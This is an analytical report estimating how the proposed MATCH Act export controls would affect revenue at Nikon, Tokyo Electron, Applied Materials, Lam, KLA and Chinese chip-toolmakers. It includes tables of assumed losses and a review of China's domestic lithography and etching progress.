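Nikon's Precision Equipment division includes both its chip scanners and its machines for making display panels. In the year to March 2026, the division had revenue of ¥167.3 billion, a quarter of the group's ¥677.2 billion, according to Nikon's accounts. Cameras and lenses brought in much more. Chinese customers provided ¥81.6 billion of the division's revenue, or 49%, up from 44% a year earlier.

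Much of that 49% must come from lithography machines for display panels, which the bill does not target. Panel makers use these machines to pattern the transistors behind each pixel on large sheets of glass. Chinese companies make most of the world's LCD panels. Nikon sold 32 panel machines that year, and in February Nikon (2026) put its share of the panel machine market at more than 50%.

The accounts also suggest that China was not the main buyer of Nikon's most recent immersion scanners. Between the last two financial years, Nikon's sales of these scanners fell from three to none. The division's revenue from China fell by ¥6.3 billion, while its revenue from the group of countries that includes South Korea and Taiwan fell by ¥27.9 billion. This evidence is weak because changes in sales of panel-making equipment could have produced the same pattern.

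Nikon does not publish the price of its immersion scanners, so this report estimates it from ASML's. @lithos_graphein values the roughly 350 ASML immersion scanners in China at more than $25 billion, or about $71 million each. That is about ¥11 billion at ¥155 to the dollar, the rate Nikon uses in its forecasts. The estimates below use ¥8 billion because Nikon's chief executive, Yasuhiro Ohmura, advertises lower prices than ASML's.

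The bill would also stop Nikon from selling older scanners to covered facilities, and perhaps from servicing them. The loss depends on how much of the division's Chinese revenue comes from chip equipment and how much of that comes from covered facilities. Neither share is known, so the middle rows of the table use guesses for both. The row for the year to March 2027 compares the loss with Nikon's May forecast of ¥188 billion for the division and with the forecast of ¥722 billion for the group in its *Notice Regarding the Revision of the Consolidated Financial Forecast* (2026).

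| Assumption | Sales lost | Share of division | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion ban alone, on sales in the year to March 2026 | none | 0% | 0% |
| Immersion ban alone, if all three scanners forecast for the year to March 2027 were for Chinese-owned fabs | ¥24bn | 13% | 3% |
| A quarter of the division's Chinese revenue is from chip equipment, and half of that from covered facilities | ¥10bn | 6% | 1.5% |
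| Half is from chip equipment, and three-quarters of that from covered facilities | ¥31bn | 18% | 4.5% |
| The division loses all its revenue from China, including panel machines | ¥82bn | 49% | 12% |

Even in the last row, which is much worse than anything the bill would do, the Nikon group loses 12% of its revenue. ASML would lose 15–17% of its sales before finding other buyers, so Nikon would lose less in proportion to sales and far less in money. The $9 billion of ASML's sales that IO+ describes as at risk is about 17 times what Nikon's division earned in China.

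These figures come from a poor year, however. Nikon sold 11 immersion scanners in the year to March 2024, and selling that many again would bring in about ¥88 billion. Nikon has not published the buyers' names, but some of the scanners may well have gone to China, where fabs were stocking up on foreign equipment at the time.

Nikon makes little profit. Its Precision Equipment division lost ¥4.6 billion in the year to March 2026, and the group lost ¥112.4 billion, mostly because it wrote down the value of its metal 3D-printing business. In October, Nikon raised its forecast of group operating profit for the current year from ¥11 billion to ¥16.5 billion, partly because Precision Equipment had earned more from servicing than expected.

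The group's gross margin was about 41% last year. At 40%, an ¥8 billion scanner would contribute ¥3.2 billion to profit. Losing one such sale would cut the group's forecast operating profit by about a fifth, and losing all three by 58%. The comparable figure for ASML under the original bill was 24%. Nikon could therefore lose a larger share of its profit than ASML, but only if its next immersion customers are Chinese-owned fabs. The regional figures give little reason to expect that.

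### Could Nikon gain from the ban?

Nikon is counting on lithography for its recovery. It plans to spend ¥360 billion on growth by fiscal 2030, and Ohmura says much of it will go to chip lithography (Jiji Press, *Nikon to Focus Investment on Semiconductor Business*, 2026). The company wants to raise the Precision Equipment division's revenue by 55%. In May, Nikon (2026) told investors that its existing dry and immersion ArF scanners would be the main source of earnings growth in the short to medium term, and that several major chipmakers were making more specific enquiries about them. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) cites an interview with the newspaper Nikkei in which Ohmura said purchase orders were "nearing".

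This is a good time for Nikon to try to win customers outside China, because ASML cannot meet demand and chipmakers facing a long wait for its scanners have a reason to consider Nikon's. A ban on sales to China would shorten that wait. ASML's immersion sales to Chinese-owned fabs are worth about €5.5 billion a year at 2026 levels, or very roughly 90 scanners at $71 million each. If ASML offered those scanners to customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, Nikon would be trying to sell three scanners against about 90 more from ASML. The ban could therefore hurt Nikon more by making it harder to win customers outside China than by reducing its sales to China.

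Van Gerven points out that a Nikon scanner, though cheaper, must also work alongside the ASML machines that a fab already has. Every projection lens distorts its image slightly, and scanners of the same make tend to distort it in similar ways. When two ASML scanners print successive layers, many of the errors therefore coincide and the patterns still line up. A Nikon scanner has to measure the distortion that the ASML machine left in the layer below and reproduce it to within a few nanometres. Engineers can do this, but the fab has to spend months proving that it works, on machines that could otherwise be making chips.

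Nikon might gain a little in China. Fabs that are not covered facilities could still buy dry scanners, which can print some of the less demanding layers that would otherwise be printed on immersion machines. In slides published in May, Nikon forecast that its sales of dry ArF scanners would rise from three to seven in the current year, and it had just shipped the first unit of a new model, the NSR-S333F. But ASML also sells dry ArF scanners and would be seeking other Chinese sales to replace those it had lost.

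A rush of orders before the ban took effect could also help Nikon. The division held ¥127 billion of inventory at the end of March, equal to about nine months of its sales. Some of that may be scanners that customers had postponed. Nikon would still need Japanese export licences for the more advanced scanners.

Nikon could not profit for long from a ban that applied only to Dutch machines, because the US government would have to impose its own controls on Japanese machines if Japan did not adopt matching ones. Nikon depends less than ASML on American lasers, since Japan's Gigaphoton makes the kind its scanners need, but the chips in its machines would still bring them under American rules. Nikon's sales in the United States, mostly cameras, medical equipment and other products, came to ¥166.3 billion last year, twice what its Precision Equipment business earned in China. The company therefore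 seems unlikely to risk a dispute with the US government over a few scanners.

Canon is less exposed because it sells only dry scanners, mainly for older chips and for packaging. It would lose sales to covered facilities, but the immersion ban would not reduce its sales.

### Tokyo Electron has more money at stake

Roughly two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's ¥2.4 trillion in sales in the year to March 2025 came from China. That is nearly ¥1 trillion, about twelve times the sales of Nikon's Precision Equipment division there the following year. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales had peaked at nearly half in the spring of 2024, and it has probably fallen further as chipmakers elsewhere have spent more on AI.

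The bill would affect this revenue mainly through the rules on covered facilities. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC could no longer buy Tokyo Electron's etching, deposition, cleaning or coating machines, even ordinary ones, or spare parts for those they already own. The first House version and the Senate bill would also stop the company from servicing its machines there, so it would lose regular service income too. Some of its most advanced etching and deposition machines would also come under the country-wide control, because they fall into the control-list categories that every version of the bill includes.

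A rough estimate of the loss multiplies China's share of sales by the share of Chinese sales that goes to covered facilities. The second number is a guess, and so is the lower value for the first:

| China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales | Half from covered facilities | Three-quarters from covered facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% of all sales lost | 30% |
| 30% | 15% | 23% |

Tokyo Electron could therefore lose a larger share of its sales than ASML, although debate about the bill has mostly focused on ASML. But these figures may be too high for the House substitute, which names fewer companies and might let servicing continue. China's share of sales also includes sales to foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, which could keep buying, and to many smaller Chinese fabs that make only older chips.

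Tokyo Electron would indirectly lose some sales because of the immersion ban. A fab normally connects each scanner to a coating and developing machine, and a robot passes wafers between them. Tokyo Electron makes most of the world's coating and developing machines. A Chinese-owned fab that could not get a new immersion scanner would not need the machine that goes with it, even if the fab was not a covered facility. It would also need fewer etching and deposition machines if it had to postpone an expansion. But a fab that used repeated patterning to try to get finer patterns from its old scanners would need more etching and deposition machines.

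Tokyo Electron earns part of the revenue at risk because American rules have largely kept Applied Materials and Lam out of China's advanced fabs. The bill's sponsors want to end that advantage, so they intend this loss. Tokyo Electron would probably lose some of this revenue anyway, because Chinese toolmakers are catching up fastest in etching and deposition.

Tokyo Electron would at least face the ban when business is good. dpa-AFX's *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026) reports that its profit rose significantly in the first half of its financial year (April to September). If customers outside China want more machines than it can make, it can redirect some of its output to them, as ASML could.

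### The ban on cryogenic etching

The first House version and the Senate bill also name cryogenic etching machines, a market that Tokyo Electron and Lam dominate, according to Tom's Hardware. These machines cool the wafer to far below freezing while etching the deep holes in NAND flash memory. At ordinary temperatures, the etching gases also eat into the sides of the holes and make them bulge. Cooling slows this damage and lets the machine etch downwards faster. In 2023, Tokyo Electron announced a cryogenic process that it said could etch a hole 10 micrometres deep in 33 minutes.

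House sponsors dropped the named ban in April, but this probably preserved few sales for Tokyo Electron. YMTC is the obvious Chinese customer for a cryogenic etching machine. The House substitute keeps YMTC on its list of covered companies if US rules already restricted it at the start of 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that it has been on the Entity List since 2022. YMTC therefore could not buy the machine even without the named ban. Samsung's NAND plant in Xi'an could probably buy it either way because of the exception for existing foreign-owned fabs. The change clearly protects only sales to Chinese-owned fabs that are not covered facilities, and few of them would need such a tool.

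Tom's Hardware gives a different reason for calling the concession narrower than it looks. It says BIS already restricts cryogenic etching tools bound for advanced-node fabs. Those restrictions apply to Lam, but BIS has largely exempted exports from Japan. Tokyo Electron's present limits come from Japanese licensing, so the bill's rules on covered facilities would be a real change for the company.

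### Tokyo has said little

Japan already requires a licence to export many of the machines at issue. Its 2023 list consists mostly of deposition, etching and cleaning equipment, so it covers far more of the types of machine that Tokyo Electron makes than of those that Nikon makes. But Japanese officials decide each application individually, whereas the bill would have the US government and its allies normally refuse applications.

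The Japanese government has said very little in public about the bill and has mounted no public campaign comparable to the Dutch government's. In April, Tom's Hardware reported that both governments had declined to comment. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson said it was not the ministry's role to comment on another country's draft legislation, according to Digital Today. By late November, however, the Dutch trade minister was telling parliament that his main priority was to get the MATCH Act out of the defence bill, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. Several ministers raised the issue with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video.

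Tokyo's silence does not mean that it agrees with the bill. Japan tends to handle chip controls discreetly, and it may be lobbying in private. It also has no equivalent of the EU to share the risk of a quarrel with Washington. Openly supporting the bill would also be risky, because Beijing can retaliate against Japanese companies. Japan is already in a dispute with China. In September it protested against Chinese controls that would limit its exports of an important chipmaking chemical, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026).

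Nikon also did not mention the bill in its May results slides, where it discussed exchange rates and tariffs, or in its October forecast, where it discussed tariff refunds. It had no immersion sales last year and forecasts three, so it may not consider the bill important enough to tell investors about.

It is less certain whether Japan could match the American controls in time. Benson and Linafelter of CSIS argue that neither Japan nor the Netherlands can impose controls on items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on common export-control lists. They add that both would need long and difficult legislative work. The first claim seems to contradict what happened in 2023, when both governments controlled chipmaking equipment that was not on the Wassenaar list. Japan's trade ministry applied its final rules less than four months after publishing the draft,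 which would meet even the bill's shorter deadline of 150 days.

Japan would find it harder to adopt a policy of refusing export licences than to lengthen its list of controlled items. Its rules do not single out China, so a formal instruction to refuse applications for exports to China would be a provocation that Tokyo has so far avoided. CSIS adds that President Trump's recent comments about Japan have made closer cooperation less popular there, and that BIS has lost many of the officials who negotiated earlier agreements.

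Japan could still find it worthwhile to impose its own export controls, because under the Senate bill it could then avoid American control over its toolmakers whatever the Dutch decided. Nikon and Tokyo Electron would lose about the same sales either way, but they would apply for licences in Tokyo instead of Washington. Japanese officials would also decide how to treat spare parts and service visits, where the bill's wording is least clear.

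## Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA

The bill's sponsors present it partly as help for the three big American toolmakers, which already follow many of the rules it would impose on Tokyo Electron and ASML. But all three still sell a great deal in China, mostly to fabs that make older kinds of chips. The bill would bar all toolmakers, including the American ones, from supplying some of those fabs.

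### What the three firms earn in China

Applied Materials sells the widest range of machines of the three. Applied Materials (2025) reported revenue of $28.37 billion for the financial year to October 2025. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told analysts that China's share of equipment and service revenue was 28% for the year and 25% in the last quarter, according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2025). Those percentages exclude Applied's machines for making display panels, which bring in about $1.1 billion a year. Applied's total sales to China were therefore between $7.6 billion, if none of the display machines went there, and $8.7 billion, if they all did.

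Lam and KLA each earned roughly a third of their revenue from China in the financial year that ended in June 2025.

| Company | Year ended | Total revenue | From China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | October 2025 | $28.4bn | $7.6–8.7bn | 27–31% |
| Lam Research | June 2025 | $18.4bn | about $6.3bn | about 34% |
| KLA | June 2025 | $12.2bn | about $4.0bn | about 33% |
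| Together | | $59.0bn | $17.9–19.0bn | 30–32% |

Tom's Hardware puts the three firms' combined China revenue in 2025 at $19 billion. That figure is at the top of the range in the table, so it looks about right if "2025" means each company's financial year.

China's share of Applied's revenue has fallen since then, but sales there have hardly changed. Applied Materials' August *Form 8-K* (2026) shows $2.51 billion of revenue from China in the quarter to 26 July, against $2.55 billion a year earlier. China's share dropped from 35% to 28% because revenue from everywhere else grew by 39%. Kwon's *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (2026) reports that Applied's revenue was $34.45 billion for the year to October 2026. If China's share for the year was the same as in the July quarter, about $9.5 billion of that came from China.

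In October 2025 Lam also said it expected China to fall below 30% of its revenue, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*. Lam Research (2026) reported revenue of $6.72 billion for the quarter to June 2026. A 30% share of that would be about $2.0 billion, more than the $1.6 billion a quarter that Lam averaged in China in the year to June 2025. A falling share of revenue from China is therefore poor evidence that American toolmakers are leaving the Chinese market.

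### How sales held up while shipments fell

Tom's Hardware adds that the three firms earned the $19 billion even though direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%. The article gives no source for the 34%, so it is unclear which goods or months it covers. The firms' combined China revenue fell by only about a tenth, from roughly $20–21 billion in the previous financial year.

American export figures count machines by where they were shipped from, while a company's China revenue counts sales by where the customer is. When Lam builds an etching machine in Malaysia and sends it to Shanghai, the sale adds to Lam's China revenue but not to American exports. Figures for goods shipments also exclude service work.

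Suppose a company sells $100 million of machines a year in China, half built in the United States and half in Asia. If its shipments from the United States fall by 34%, from $50 million to $33 million, it can keep its sales at $100 million by shipping $17 million more from its Asian factories.

All three have the factories to do this. Lam's largest factory is in Penang, Malaysia, and KLA makes machines in Singapore and Israel. Applied has long had a factory in Singapore and has just added the $500 million Tampines Campus, which more than doubles its advanced clean-room space there. The company says the site will serve worldwide demand for AI chips. Lower costs and being close to customers in Taiwan and South Korea would justify building in Asia even without export controls.

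Building machines abroad can also change which American rules apply. A machine made in California needs a licence for shipment to any company on the Entity List, even if the fab receiving it makes only older kinds of chip. A machine made in Singapore may not need one if less than 25% of its value is controlled US content and no Foreign Direct Product Rule covers it. The rule on "US persons" still stops American companies from supplying Chinese-owned advanced-node fabs, wherever the machines are built. So overseas production mainly helps with sales to fabs that make older chips and belong to Entity List companies such as SMIC.

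BIS has already narrowed this route. Its December 2024 rules exempt Japan and the Netherlands but not Singapore or Malaysia, so the most advanced tools built in those last two countries already fall under American control if they contain a US-origin chip. The bill would remove most of what remains. With a threshold of zero, a machine Applied built in Singapore with any controlled American parts would need a licence for any covered facility, as it would if built in California.

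Companies can face penalties even under the present rules. Applied Materials (2026) disclosed that it settled with BIS in February 2026 over exports to a customer in China. The charge was $253 million, or about a tenth of what the company earns in China in a quarter. The Justice Department and the securities regulator closed their inquiries without action. Press reports in 2023 had described an investigation into equipment that Applied sent to SMIC through South Korea. An American machine remains American under the export rules even if it is shipped through a foreign subsidiary.

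### The older fabs are the real issue

US rules largely bar the three companies from selling to China's advanced fabs, so most of their remaining revenue from the country must come from other customers. These include older fabs owned by the groups the bill names, older fabs owned by other Chinese companies, and foreign-owned plants such as Samsung's in Xi'an. The bill would treat each kind of customer differently, and the treatment of some varies between versions of the text.

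| Customer in China | US toolmakers today | House substitute, 22 April | First House version and Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced-node fab, Chinese-owned | Licences normally refused | Normally refused | Always refused |
| SMIC's older fabs | Licence needed for US items, often granted | Normally refused | Always refused |
| CXMT's fabs below the advanced threshold | Mostly open | Depends on whether US rules already restricted CXMT on 1 January 2026 | Always refused |
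| Hua Hong's older fabs | Mostly open | Open, except for listed tools | Always refused |
| Older fabs of other Chinese companies | Mostly open | Open, except for listed tools | Open, except for a longer list of tools |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs | Open, with US approval where needed | Exempt | Exempt, unless a tie to a named group makes them covered |

CXMT could matter more than any other company in the table because it is adding several new fabs and makes DRAM, one of the toolmakers' fastest-growing markets. DRAM made up 26% of Applied's chip equipment sales in the July quarter, up from 22% a year earlier.

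Whether the substitute covers CXMT depends on what counts as an existing restriction. At the start of 2026 CXMT was not on the Entity List, the clearest kind of end-user control, but the American end-use rule applied to any of its fabs that made DRAM beyond the advanced threshold. If an official decided that a restriction on one fab was enough, all of CXMT's fabs would become covered facilities, while a stricter reading would leave out the older ones.

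### A worked example: Applied Materials

Applied reports its sales to China as a single number, so any estimate of its losses has to assume how those sales divide between customers. The calculation below starts from estimated sales of $9.5 billion for the year to October 2026. It assumes a fifth of this came from foreign-owned fabs and display-panel makers, which leaves $7.6 billion from Chinese-owned chip fabs. It also assumes service and parts make up a fifth of sales to those fabs, as they do for Applied worldwide.

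The narrow reading is based on the House substitute. It treats CXMT's older fabs as open and assumes that covered facilities account for a quarter of the $7.6 billion. In this scenario, BIS licenses routine service and related parts, so Applied loses only sales of new machines to these customers.

The broad reading follows the first House version. It covers all five named groups and their affiliates, which account for 60% of the $7.6 billion. Applied loses both equipment and service sales to them. It also loses a quarter of its equipment sales to other Chinese fabs, because the first version put a wider range of tools under the country-wide control.

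| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to covered facilities before the ban | $1.9bn | $4.6bn |
| Equipment sales lost there | $1.5bn | $3.6bn |
| Service and parts lost there | none | $0.9bn |
| Equipment sales lost at other Chinese fabs | none | $0.6bn |
| Total lost | $1.5bn | $5.2bn |
| Share of Applied's revenue | 4% | 15% |
| Share of its operating income | about 8% | about 24% |

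The last row uses Applied's gross margins of about 55% on equipment and 35% on service, and assumes its other costs stay the same. Although the bill is meant to help Applied, on the broad reading the company would lose about as large a share of its sales and profit as ASML would under the original bill.

In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. The Particle.news digest *Applied Materials Beats Q4, Lifts Outlook as China Curbs Darken 2026* reports that Applied expected the wider rules to cost it roughly $600 million in the 2026 financial year. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The $600 million is less than 2% of Applied's annual revenue, but it covers only the subsidiaries of listed companies. It excludes the parent companies' own older fabs, as well as CXMT and Hua Hong, so even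 the narrow reading of the MATCH Act should produce a larger loss.

Lam's result would depend more on memory chips, because its etching machines are especially important for NAND. It has already lost much of its business with YMTC because of the Entity List, so any further losses from the bill would also depend largely on CXMT. KLA might lose less service income than the other two under a generous licensing policy, but it would have the same difficulty selling new machines.

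### What the Americans have lost to their allied rivals

In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, the sponsors make the commercial argument that allied companies are "backfilling U.S. tools" because American controls are stricter. Ricketts says that the present arrangement "puts American companies last". The release also quotes a supporter, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who says that foreign suppliers have been able to "free ride" while the United States bears the cost of the controls.

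Some supporters overstate the disadvantage American companies face in China. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* endorsing the bill contrasts American companies, which are restricted from selling to China, with Dutch and Japanese ones, which it says can sell and service their tools there. Despite the restrictions, American companies still earned about $19 billion in China. Chris McGuire, another supporter quoted in the sponsors' release, notes that chipmaking equipment is the third-largest American export to China.

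After the October 2022 rules came out, Applied expected to lose up to $2.5 billion of sales in the following financial year, Lam $2.0–2.5 billion in 2023, and KLA $600–900 million. Together, they expected to lose at most about $5.9 billion. The market they lost has grown quickly since. Bernstein's analysts estimate that China spent $19.2 billion on equipment for advanced logic in 2025. If American firms had won a third of that, they would have sold about $6 billion more.

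Tokyo Electron cannot have taken all of this. Its sales in China totalled nearly ¥1 trillion in the year to March 2025, or about $6.4 billion at ¥155 to the dollar. Much of that came from older fabs, where the American firms could compete, and some from coating and developing machines, which have no strong American rival. If a third of its Chinese sales replaced American ones, Tokyo Electron gained about $2 billion a year from the difference in rules. Smaller Japanese firms such as Screen and Kokusai Electric must have gained too, and Chinese toolmakers probably took much of the rest.

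The three American companies have lost very little business to ASML. ASML mainly sells lithography scanners, which none of the three makes, and competes with KLA and Applied only in measurement and inspection. Its sales of measurement and inspection machines in China were probably around €0.5 billion in 2025, and KLA and Applied would not have won all of those sales.

Sales of ASML's scanners help the American companies sell their own machines, just as they help Tokyo Electron. If the bill stopped an older Chinese fab from buying an immersion scanner, the fab might also cancel orders from Applied and Lam, even if the bill allowed those sales.

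The complaint about unequal rules is justified, particularly against Japan. But the business that has gone to allied rivals is probably worth a few billion dollars a year, and the three American firms still have several times that much business to lose in China.

### If Chinese buyers are closed to everyone

The bill would stop Tokyo Electron from selling to SMIC's advanced fabs, but it wouldn't let Lam sell there instead. American firms would recover none of the business they have lost in China. Any gain would have to come from weaker competitors or from customers in other countries.

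If Tokyo Electron lost its Chinese customers, it would have less money for research, which could help Applied and Lam in every market over five or ten years. In the short run, the loss might hurt them, because Tokyo Electron would offer its spare machines to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where Applied and Lam earn most of their money. This would have little effect while those chipmakers want more machines than the industry can build, but in a downturn it would probably push prices down.

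The other possible gain is that other countries would make the chips China cannot. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, House China committee chair John Moolenaar says the bill would ensure that the next decade's growth in chip manufacturing takes place in the United States and allied countries.

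Suppose the ban cuts spending by covered companies by $10 billion a year, of which $2 billion would have gone to the three American firms. If those firms win a third of equipment spending outside China, that spending would have to rise by $6 billion a year to make up the $2 billion, so 60% of the lost Chinese investment would have to move abroad.

Demand for memory chips could quite possibly move to fabs outside China, because memory is in short supply. If CXMT could not expand, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have a reason to build more, and all three buy American tools. But they would also need clean-room space, and the summary of Lam's October 2025 call lists a shortage of it among the limits on growth. New clean rooms outside China take two or three years to build, so the toolmakers would lose Chinese sales before they gained orders elsewhere. Demand for older, cheaper chips is less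 likely to move, because Chinese fabs sell many of them at prices that foreign fabs would struggle to match.

Strong demand makes the MATCH Act a less urgent concern for the companies. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) reports that Applied expects its chip equipment business to grow by more than 40% in calendar 2026. In the July quarter, its revenue outside China was $1.9 billion higher than a year earlier. Under the broad reading above, Applied would lose about $1.3 billion a quarter. One year of growth at that pace would more than cover the loss, although Applied would still be worse off than if it had kept those sales.

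American memory makers may have the most to gain from the MATCH Act. Micron, which competes directly with CXMT, is based in Idaho and is building fabs there and in New York. Idaho's Jim Risch and New York's Chuck Schumer are co-sponsors of the Senate bill, and three of the House bill's ten original co-sponsors represent New York districts. None of the ten represents California, where Applied, Lam and KLA are based. This pattern may help explain why a measure that risks so much American equipment revenue has had so much support, though it does not show that Micron is behind the bill.

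### What the industry has asked for

The sponsors' two press releases include endorsements from nine people and organisations, nearly all of them think tanks, advocacy groups or their staff. None is a toolmaker or a trade association. If Applied, Lam and KLA had thought the bill would clearly help them, the sponsors would presumably have been glad to quote them.

The companies themselves have complained about this imbalance. In 2024 they reportedly told US officials that the existing policy was hurting American firms without stopping China's progress. They may want stricter rules for their rivals, looser rules for themselves, or both. Lobbying disclosures would not show which, because US law requires companies to list the bills they lobby on but not whether they support or oppose them.

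Changes to the text give some indirect evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that the sponsors' revised draft of 16 April removed two provisions that "had drawn significant opposition". One banned cryogenic etching tools, a market that Lam shares with Tokyo Electron. The other created an automatic presumption against licences for servicing. That draft still listed all five Chinese groups, but by 22 April the substitute had dropped Huawei and Hua Hong. Removing Hua Hong particularly helps American toolmakers, because Hua Hong mostly makes older chips and these toolmakers can still sell to it.

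The substitute also added a clause under which nothing in the Act directs the government to impose controls that allies do not match. Applied, Lam and KLA would probably benefit from this more than anyone else. Together, the changes look much like what a toolmaker would request, though outsiders cannot tell whether the companies asked for any of them.

The members of SEMI, the industry's main trade body, include the three American firms as well as ASML and Tokyo Electron, so a strong statement for or against the bill would set some of its largest members against others. SEMI has long urged Washington to agree on export controls with allies instead of acting alone. The bill would begin with such talks, but it would apply American rules to Dutch and Japanese machines if the talks failed.

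The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, did not include the MATCH Act among the measures it highlighted for support in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent to the leaders of both armed services committees in October. It highlighted longer procurement contracts, the sharing of information about cyberattacks and an extension for the Export-Import Bank, among others. It also backed a measure against organised retail crime in the Senate manager's amendment, which reportedly also contained the MATCH Act.

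The American firms also have reason to lobby over timing. If the Senate bill's waiver meant that the new rules applied to them up to 90 days before they applied to Tokyo Electron, SMIC could use the gap to order tools for its older fabs from Japan. Starting both sets of rules on the same day would help the American firms more than most changes to the list of tools.

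## Chinese toolmakers and Beijing's countermeasures

The loss estimates for ASML, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials count only sales that the bill would forbid. Losses could be larger if Chinese fabs stop buying foreign machines that are still legal, or if Beijing punishes foreign toolmakers for obeying American rules. Chinese fabs are already well into replacing foreign etching and deposition machines. As of early December 2026, Beijing had threatened to retaliate over the bill but had not done so.

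### Prototype, trial and production

News about Chinese tools often conflates three stages. A prototype shows that a design can work. In a fab trial, a customer installs the machine and compares its wafers with those from the foreign tool it might replace. 张 (2026), in *半导体设备企业三季报*, a review of Chinese toolmakers' results, puts this validation at 3 to 24 months. In volume production, fabs run many of the machines every day to make chips for sale. Press reports also use "mass production" to mean that a toolmaker has started building machines in series, which is a much weaker claim.

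| Machine | Chinese maker | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | State-backed project | Prototype |
| Immersion DUV scanner | Aishengna | First few machines, in or near fab trials |
| Dry KrF and i-line scanners | SMEE | Volume production |
| Machines for growing crystal layers | AMEC | Fab trials |
| Coating and developing machines | Naura | First batch deliveries |
| Etching machines for most steps | AMEC, Naura | Volume production |
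| Metal deposition machines and furnaces | Naura | Volume production |

Most of these entries rest on the makers' own claims, since Chinese fabs say little about how well the machines work.

### Etching and deposition

Naura, the biggest Chinese toolmaker, sells machines for most production steps other than lithography. Its revenue for January to September 2026 was 31.5 billion yuan, up 15%, according to 证券时报's *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜* (2026). At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is an annual rate of about $6 billion, compared with the roughly $9.5 billion Applied earns in China. 中财网's *北方华创Q3利润环比增16.5% 平台化放量驱动估值切换* (2026), a short digest of brokers' research, says Naura has delivered more than 1,000 metal deposition machines and more than 1,000 vertical furnaces. It also mentions the first batches of coating and developing machines, a market that Tokyo Electron dominates.

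AMEC, a Shanghai company, specializes in etching machines. Its nine-month revenue rose 28% to 10.3 billion yuan. 第一财经's *中微公司：前三季度净利润41.34亿元，同比增长241.31%* (2026) reports the company's statement that its machines now perform several key etching steps in large-scale production of advanced logic and memory chips. 杨's *中微公司前三季营收首破百亿，净利暴涨超241%* (2026) reports that AMEC says more than 9,300 of its chambers are in production on over 220 lines in China and abroad, and that its etching machines cover more than 95% of uses. That percentage is a share of the kinds of etching, and the rest may well include the hardest.

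Etching deep holes for memory chips is a good test of Chinese toolmakers. 中财网's *中微公司高深宽比刻蚀突破 DRAM订单加速放量* (2026) reports that AMEC is delivering machines in batches that etch holes 60 times as deep as they are wide, and that a 90:1 model has passed validation. At 10 micrometres, the depth Tokyo Electron advertised for its cryogenic process, a 60:1 hole is about 170 nanometres wide and a 90:1 hole about 110. Narrower holes let a chipmaker fit more memory on each chip. If the 90:1 machine also proves reliable, YMTC would have less need for the tools that the first House version of the MATCH Act banned by name.

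AMEC's net profit more than tripled, but this is poor evidence of technical progress. By 张's figures, about 70% of the 4.1 billion yuan came from pre-tax gains on shares in other companies.

Neither AMEC nor Naura is short of orders. AMEC had a backlog of over 18 billion yuan, with deliveries booked into the first half of 2027. Naura's revenue grew only 1.3% in the third quarter, and the company said shortages of some supplies were straining deliveries, according to 每日经济新闻's *北方华创：第三季度净利润同比增长5%* (2026). Sales can also grow slowly despite a full order book because machines bring in revenue only after a customer accepts them.

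### Scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) showed models of two new scanners at a Shanghai trade fair in November. According to 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), SMEE says that Chinese suppliers make over 90% of the key parts, and that several machines are running on leading logic and memory lines and are available for use more than 92% of the time. SMEE admits that overlay and throughput still trail the best foreign machines.

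These are production tools, but they are dry KrF and i-line scanners. Dry ArF scanners and then immersion scanners come between them and the machines China most needs. SMEE's progress therefore threatens Nikon and Canon, which sell many of the older types, before it threatens most of ASML's Chinese business.

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company with no website, is responsible for China's immersion scanners. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Aishengna has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked start-up that began testing a prototype in 2025. The Information, an American technology news site, had reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong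 and CXMT. Reuters' source expected more testing and said the machine was far from a match for ASML's. JPMorgan's analysts drew the same distinction as the table, between producing a handful of scanners and producing scanners that stay accurate over thousands of wafers.

It is unclear whether any of Aishengna's machines had reached a fab by December. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had delivered its first five. But Reuters had described delivery as still to come on 29 July, and Chiu wrote in late October that chipmakers might receive a first machine by the end of the year. Five is also the number planned for the whole of 2026, so DIGITIMES may have mistaken the plan for a delivery.

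If the plan holds, the 20 scanners in 2027 would equal less than a quarter of the roughly 90 that ASML sells to Chinese-owned fabs each year. They would cover about 60% of the 34 replacements China would need each year at the middle failure rate assumed earlier, or 30% if each did half the work of an ASML machine.

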